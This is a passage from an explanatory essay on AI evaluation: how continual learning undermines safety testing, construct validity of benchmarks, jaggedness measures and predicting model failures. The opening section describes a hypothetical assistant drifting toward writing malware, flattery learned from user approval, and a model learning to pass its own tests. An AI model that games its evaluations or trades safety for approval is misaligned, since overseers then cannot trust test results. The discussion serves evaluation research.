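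Current agents can do some of this by keeping notes, but the notes don't change the model's parameters. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what happens if the parameters change too. Today, developers train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, so the test results apply to the model people use until the next update. If the model keeps learning after release, people will be using a different version from the one that was tested.

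The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Some users then object because they are security professionals with a good reason to ask. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also lose earlier safety training as new learning overwrites the same parameters. The GPT-4o update shows that learning from user satisfaction is a realistic concern, since training on users' approval contributed to the model's flattery.

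Everyday failures could spread in the same way. Tülu 3 learned from a few hundred examples to deny true inventions, and a model that learns from corrections could also pick up the wrong cue. The clinic's agent might learn to avoid all Wednesdays or all afternoons. Giving every customer a separate copy would leave the developer with millions of slightly different models to test, but if all customers share one model, the clinic's correction could change how it books appointments for everyone else.

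The essay suggests that developers could keep logs of what a model learns, separate the parts that learn from the parts that implement safety behavior, and repeat the tests whenever the model has changed too much from the version they examined. None of these safeguards is fully developed. Frequent testing also has a problem, since a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them.

A limit on change would also have to be very tight to catch rare failures. If a developer allowed 0.1% of answers to differ from those of the tested version, 1.2 billion requests a week could produce 1.2 million different answers. Many of those might be improvements, but the developer would have to check them to find out, and a clean result would apply only until the model learned something else. Under the UK nuclear industry's rule, such a model would count as a new program after every update and would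 have to restart its tests.

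## What failures and benchmark scores show about general capability

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but probably misread the finer hand positions on many drawings of clocks. Some people treat results like the mathematics score as evidence of general intelligence, and others treat mistakes like the clock readings as evidence against it. Both groups draw conclusions about a very broad ability from a small number of answers.

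### What a score measures

A benchmark score shows only how one model did on one set of questions, with a particular prompt and scoring rule. A claim about "reasoning" or "mathematical ability" also needs some reason to think the questions represent that ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe things like personality directly and have to infer them from people's answers.

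In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review stops in 2024, and some newer benchmarks, such as ShellBench, are more realistic.

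Many developers use AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle similar problems with awkward numbers.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, checked what 20 benchmarks measure. GPT-4o rated how much each question requires abilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge of fields such as natural science, using 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. A good test of logic should have questions at many levels of logical difficulty and require little else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. The questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning varied mainly in how much knowledge of applied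 and social science they required. The researchers chose the cutoffs themselves, so the overall result is less informative than the individual examples.

The ratings also help explain why people disagree about whether models can reason. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning. One person could quote the highest score as evidence that the model reasons well, and another could quote the lowest as evidence that it hardly reasons at all. The benchmarks differ in how hard the reasoning is and how much specialist knowledge they need.

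Leaked questions and wrong answer keys can further distort a score. Even without these errors, a score supports conclusions only about similar questions, unless other evidence connects it to broader capability.

### What an average hides

If a benchmark has 50 types of question, with 20 questions of each type, a model that gets every question of one type wrong and all the others right scores 98%. The model is still useless to someone who needs answers to that type of question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such gaps as "holes" of high error among "pockets" of competence, and notes that a question very similar to an easy one may fall into a hole.

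An average over abilities can also hide large differences between them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57% for general intelligence, the average of ten scores ranging from 100% for mathematics to 0% for storing new long-term memories. A model that scored 57% on every ability would get the same overall score.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores in a way that can penalize weak points. For n scores a₁ to aₙ, the general formula is

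Mₚ = [(a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5 it gets 49%, and as p approaches zero its score falls to zero, because it scores zero on one of the ten abilities. The right value of p depends on how much a strength can make up for a weakness. Good mathematics doesn't help an agent remember what a customer said last month, so for that job the ordinary average is too high. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from the ten separate scores than from any average of them.

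### What a viral failure shows

A viral failure is unrepresentative because people selected it from an enormous number of answers for being striking. Suppose a strong model fails at one ordinary request in ten million and a weak one fails at one in ten thousand. After a billion requests each, the strong model has failed about 100 times and the weak one about 100,000 times. Both have failed often enough to supply many screenshots, so the existence of a single screenshot is almost no evidence of which model is stronger.

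If only one failure in a hundred is funny enough to spread, the strong model still has about a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of producing at least one viral failure, and the weak model is practically certain to produce one. Seeing a viral failure therefore multiplies the odds that the model is the weak one by only about 1.6. The number of different failures would be much better evidence, but people rarely count them or know how many requests the model handled correctly.

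Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls judging a model by trying a few questions "neither very scalable nor scientific." That criticism applies equally to people who come away impressed. Benchmark results are also selected. Kearns cites Singh and co-authors, who found that selective reporting by companies had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Developers may also train models on tasks designed to resemble the tests.

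A screenshot of a model's mistake usually doesn't show how often models make it or whether people make it too. For the car wash question, that information came later, when Wunderlich ran it repeatedly on 53 models and Rapidata asked 10,000 people. More than a quarter of those people also chose to walk, so the failure seems less bizarre than it did online.

Some less famous failures have been measured in both people and models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on puzzles in which solvers must find words that fit certain spelling rules. More than 80% of people found words such as "data," "toon" and "papa," while the models missed them more than 92% of the time. The researchers chose these words because the gap was so large, so they don't show how models do on the puzzles in general. Unlike a single screenshot, though,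 the results establish that particular words that are easy for people are hard for the models.

A viral failure may also be gone by the next version, or remain only in variants, as when ChatGPT could count the Rs in "strawberry" but not in "cranberry." Viral failures are still useful because one that anyone can reproduce disproves the claim that the model is reliable on that sort of request. A viral failure can also suggest a proper test, such as CORE-100, which uses paired scenarios.

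### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure unevenness across many tasks instead of arguing from single examples. They first express a model's result on each task relative to a group of people:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ is the average human score, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ. A z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. Using z puts tasks with different scoring systems on the same scale.

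Next they limit each z to the range from −C to C, so that one extreme result can't dominate. They suggest a C of about 3, which roughly corresponds to the top 0.1% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the limited scores z′ᵢ across the N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²],

where z̄′ is their average. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. A model that is uniformly terrible is therefore perfectly smooth, and J has to be read alongside the average.

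Their worked example uses AIME for mathematics and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, for visual reasoning.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
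| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 1.99 and −1.02 average about 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from that average, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and each is 0.91 from their average, so its J is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and its J is lower because it improved more at the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

Morris and colleagues present these figures as an illustration and don't endorse the two benchmarks. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z scores, and adding another task can change it substantially. If we added a clock-reading test on which Gemini 3 Pro scored the lower limit of −3, its J would rise from 0.91 to 2.19 without any change in the model. Someone could therefore make a model look smooth or jagged by choosing the tasks.

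Which people the models are compared with matters as much. The AIME average comes from students who had qualified for a difficult competition, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. The comparison group for the visual puzzles is closer to the general public. Most adults would solve few AIME problems or none, so if we compared the models with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

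The limit also hides how far a model is above people. A model 3 standard deviations above the average in one subject and 30 above in another gets a 3 for both. In this example, neither benchmark can give a z as high as 3. A perfect AIME score of 15 gives 2.50, and a perfect score on the visual puzzles gives 1.57. A model that solved every problem in both would still have a J of 0.47, and one that does research-level mathematics would score no higher in mathematics than a very good student.

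For everyday failures, the lower limit is the bigger problem. If people average 99% on some easy questions, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that gets 90% right has a z-score of −4.5, and a model that gets none right has a z-score of about −50. Both count as −3, although the first model's errors are a nuisance and the second model is useless for the task.

J also uses a single average for each task, so it can't predict which requests within a task will go wrong. A model could have a high average on common sense and still recommend walking to the car wash. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the jaggedness measured by benchmarks with the jaggedness users perceive. A large difference would suggest that the benchmarks are missing the kinds of request people make, though it wouldn't identify the failures.

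### A common factor across benchmarks

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a general factor. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models. In the simplest version, they assume that each model has a hidden level of general ability and each benchmark score depends partly on that level and partly on things specific to the benchmark.

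In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a public leaderboard that covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks in July 2026. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common.

This general factor may differ in kind from the one found in people. It correlated closely with the models' release dates, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kearns found that in an older set of open models, a dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. A factor like this could arise without a single underlying ability if developers improve many separate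 abilities at once by making models larger and training them on more data.

A model's average score on other benchmarks predicts its score on a new one well. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With some other statistical methods, the average predicted better than the three factors.

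Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model with capability C gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. For instance, Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

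A single index of this kind is a reasonable way to guess a model's overall score on a new benchmark, but it is much less useful for predicting everyday failures. In Wunderlich's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite got the car wash question right all ten times and the far more capable GPT-5.2 never did, so ranking the two models by general ability would have predicted the opposite result. Zhu analyzed only overall scores, which don't show individual mistakes.

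### Predicting success on individual questions

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict individual answers, which is closer to what a user needs. They ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each of the 18 scales, they estimated a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. The small DeepSeek model, for example, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical grade-school mathematics problem has demands of only 2 and 1 on those scales, so the model should solve it. Problems from a hard olympiad set have demands of around 4 or 5, so the model should often fail.

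They then trained a simple program for each model to predict success from a question's ratings. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right has a higher predicted chance of success than a question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, as does predicting the model's average score for every question. The program reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks held out of its training and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

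The accuracy of these predictions is good evidence that the ratings capture difficulty, and people who rated a sample of questions largely agreed with GPT-4o's ratings. But the predictions were worse for models that reason at length. In the 2025 preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the stronger models.

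This method is probably worst at predicting everyday failures. It works because models fail more often as the demands of a task rise, but everyday failures are by definition mistakes on requests that demand little. The car wash question needs hardly any logic or specialist knowledge, so the program would most likely predict success. The scale that measures how unusual a question is might help with strange requests, but not with an altered riddle, which the model gets wrong because it looks so familiar. Adding ratings for tempting but irrelevant details, such as a short distance, might improve the predictions, and the paired scenarios in CORE-100 would be a good test.

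Some failures may be hard to predict from the request. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined whether a monitor could tell which of an agent's several attempts at the same task would fail. Across 17 models, the predictions were worse for stronger models (correlation −0.66). A strong agent's failing runs looked much like its successful ones in the early steps.

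### Profiles of cognitive abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence based on a century of mental testing. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score.

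| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are a choice, and different weights would give a different total. The scores for GPT-5 are also more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of the level of current models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar profile that compares each system with the distribution of scores in a human sample. This comparison would show whether a system is below the typical person or below nearly everyone.

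Profiles show where to expect trouble better than a single index does. GPT-5's low score for visual processing fits models' difficulty with clocks. The zero for storing memories fits the way the shopkeeper Claudius, an older Claude model, soon went back to giving discounts. GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning fits its fluctuating results on the Alice problem.

Benchmark scores are much worse at predicting particular mistakes. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense, which the framework tests with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. In the same year, a GPT model got Yejin Choi's question about drying shirts wrong. A model can answer many questions about ordinary facts correctly and still fail to use the fact that a particular request depends on.

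### Three explanations of simple failures

Hendrycks and colleagues take simple failures as a sign that the AI systems of 2025 still lacked many of the basic abilities on which human intelligence depends. Their best evidence is GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage. Despite its skill at other tasks, GPT-5 had no stable way to learn from earlier conversations. Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle is a small-scale example of the same idea. It solved 99.9% of scrambled boards, which in a person would suggest an understanding of the puzzle, but it didn't recognize a board that was already solved.

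Another explanation is that the model has the ability but fails to use it. Wu and colleagues hold roughly this view. They found that models that had gone along with an impossible plan, such as carrying sand in an open funnel, could nearly always explain what was wrong when asked directly. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* gives some older evidence. On its 225 easy questions, models that reason before answering did about 30% better than earlier ones, perhaps because they could check their work. One question was where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas. OpenAI's o3-mini answered "in the dictionary," although C comes before T. At a higher effort setting, it thought for 49 seconds instead of 34 and correctly answered that Thanksgiving comes first on the calendar. The change on a single question could easily be chance, but the overall improvement is less likely to be.

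This explanation depends on what counts as having an ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the psychological definition of AGI for not stating whether performance after suitable prompting is enough. If it is, a model that spots the problem with the funnel when asked has the relevant ability. But users usually don't know which question to ask. An assistant that needs a reminder to check whether a plan can work lacks something users want, whether or not we call it an ability.

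The third possibility is that "jagged" mostly means different from humans. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept," because a model looks uneven only in comparison with the human pattern of abilities. They still think the gaps matter for practical reasons, and they describe general intelligence as a minimum level that a model reaches across all tasks. But their definition allows for a model that is as capable as people overall and has different strengths.

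*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, partly supports this. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong, and the researchers found no single reason for this. However, models in general did better on the puzzles that people found easier, so human and machine difficulty overlap a good deal. In the spelling puzzles, models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models estimate how hard exam questions are for students. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Because these are estimates of difficulty for students, they are weaker evidence about what is hard for the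 models themselves.

Bhatia also points out that the puzzle model shows the opposite pattern of failure from human learners, who master easy boards before hard ones. This fits the third explanation as well as the first, because the model is unlike people and also lacks something that anyone who understood the puzzle would have.

### What the mathematics results add

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and the strongest models now solve research-level problems that nobody had solved before. A system that only repeated memorized solutions could not do that, which rules out the strongest version of the first explanation. These models can carry out long and difficult reasoning, so a lack of that ability does not explain their failures.

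Success in mathematics is weak evidence that a model has the abilities needed to read clocks, solve jigsaws and complete long jobs. A mathematics problem doesn't require eyesight, a sense of time or memory of last month, and it usually states all the relevant conditions. A model could therefore be better than nearly everyone at mathematics and still lack those abilities. Misreading a clock is also weak evidence that a proof by the same model is wrong.

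The results fit the idea of lapses fairly well. A model may spend a long time on a hard problem and check each step, but answer a casual question about a car wash at once because nothing in it signals that careful work is needed. However, almost any mistake can be called a lapse if some prompt leads to the right answer, so the explanation isn't worth much unless it predicts which changes will help.

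If models are just different from people, it isn't paradoxical that a system can do research mathematics but can't read a clock. Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades without being able to do anything else. But this explanation makes few predictions, because it would have fitted equally well if models had turned out to be good at clocks and bad at mathematics.

The explanations are compatible, and different failures seem to have different causes, which a general verdict on "simple failures" would ignore. Clock reading looks like a weak ability, because extra training on artificial clocks did not carry over to real photographs. Failure on the car wash question looks more like a lapse in the GPT models that answered correctly once thinking was switched on. Models miscount letters partly because they receive text as tokens, which has no equivalent in human reading.

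### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect in four experiments.

| Experiment | An ability is missing | The model fails to use an ability | The model is only unlike people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow more thinking, without hints | Little improvement | Large improvement, including on paired versions where the answer is reversed | No clear prediction |
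| Train on a few examples | Improvement only on similar cases | Rapid improvement on unfamiliar cases too | No clear prediction |
| Test one model on many simple tasks | Failures cluster in tasks that need the same ability | Failures change with the wording and from run to run | Weak spots are balanced by tasks that people find hard and the model finds easy |
| Compare with human results on each question | Failures include many questions that need the missing ability, however easy for people | Failures are more common where a question doesn't seem to need care | Failures have little to do with how hard people find the question |

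Some of this evidence exists, and it is mixed. In Horrocks's trials, thinking corrected the answer to the car wash question for three of four GPT models, but the trials didn't include a version in which walking was right. Li and colleagues tested both versions, and their prompts to think step by step or list the necessary conditions rarely helped. That result is some evidence that lapses aren't the whole explanation, although the models they tested had less room to improve.

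Comparing which questions models fail is hard when they fail at different rates. Wu and colleagues found that weaker open models tended to fail the same impossible tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the least in common with the others. Some of this apparent difference comes from Opus failing less often, though it may also have its own peculiar weaknesses. Opus failed 45% of the tasks, compared with 91% for MiniMax-M2.7. Even if MiniMax had failed every task that Opus failed, the shared failures would make up only about half of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

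To compare models with people, researchers need human results on each question, not just an overall average. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) provides these for ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, using error rates from everyone who took it. It measures a model's accuracy separately from how closely its failures match the questions people find hard. Giving models more computing time changed which questions they solved as well as how many.

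However, an exam is a poor substitute for ordinary requests. A more useful dataset would contain thousands of everyday questions across vision, memory, planning and common sense. Each question would have a paired version with the opposite answer, along with results from a representative group of people. Researchers could then run each model many times, with and without extra thinking, and see whether its failures cluster by ability. CORE-100 is the closest so far, but it has only 100 scenarios, all about hidden constraints.
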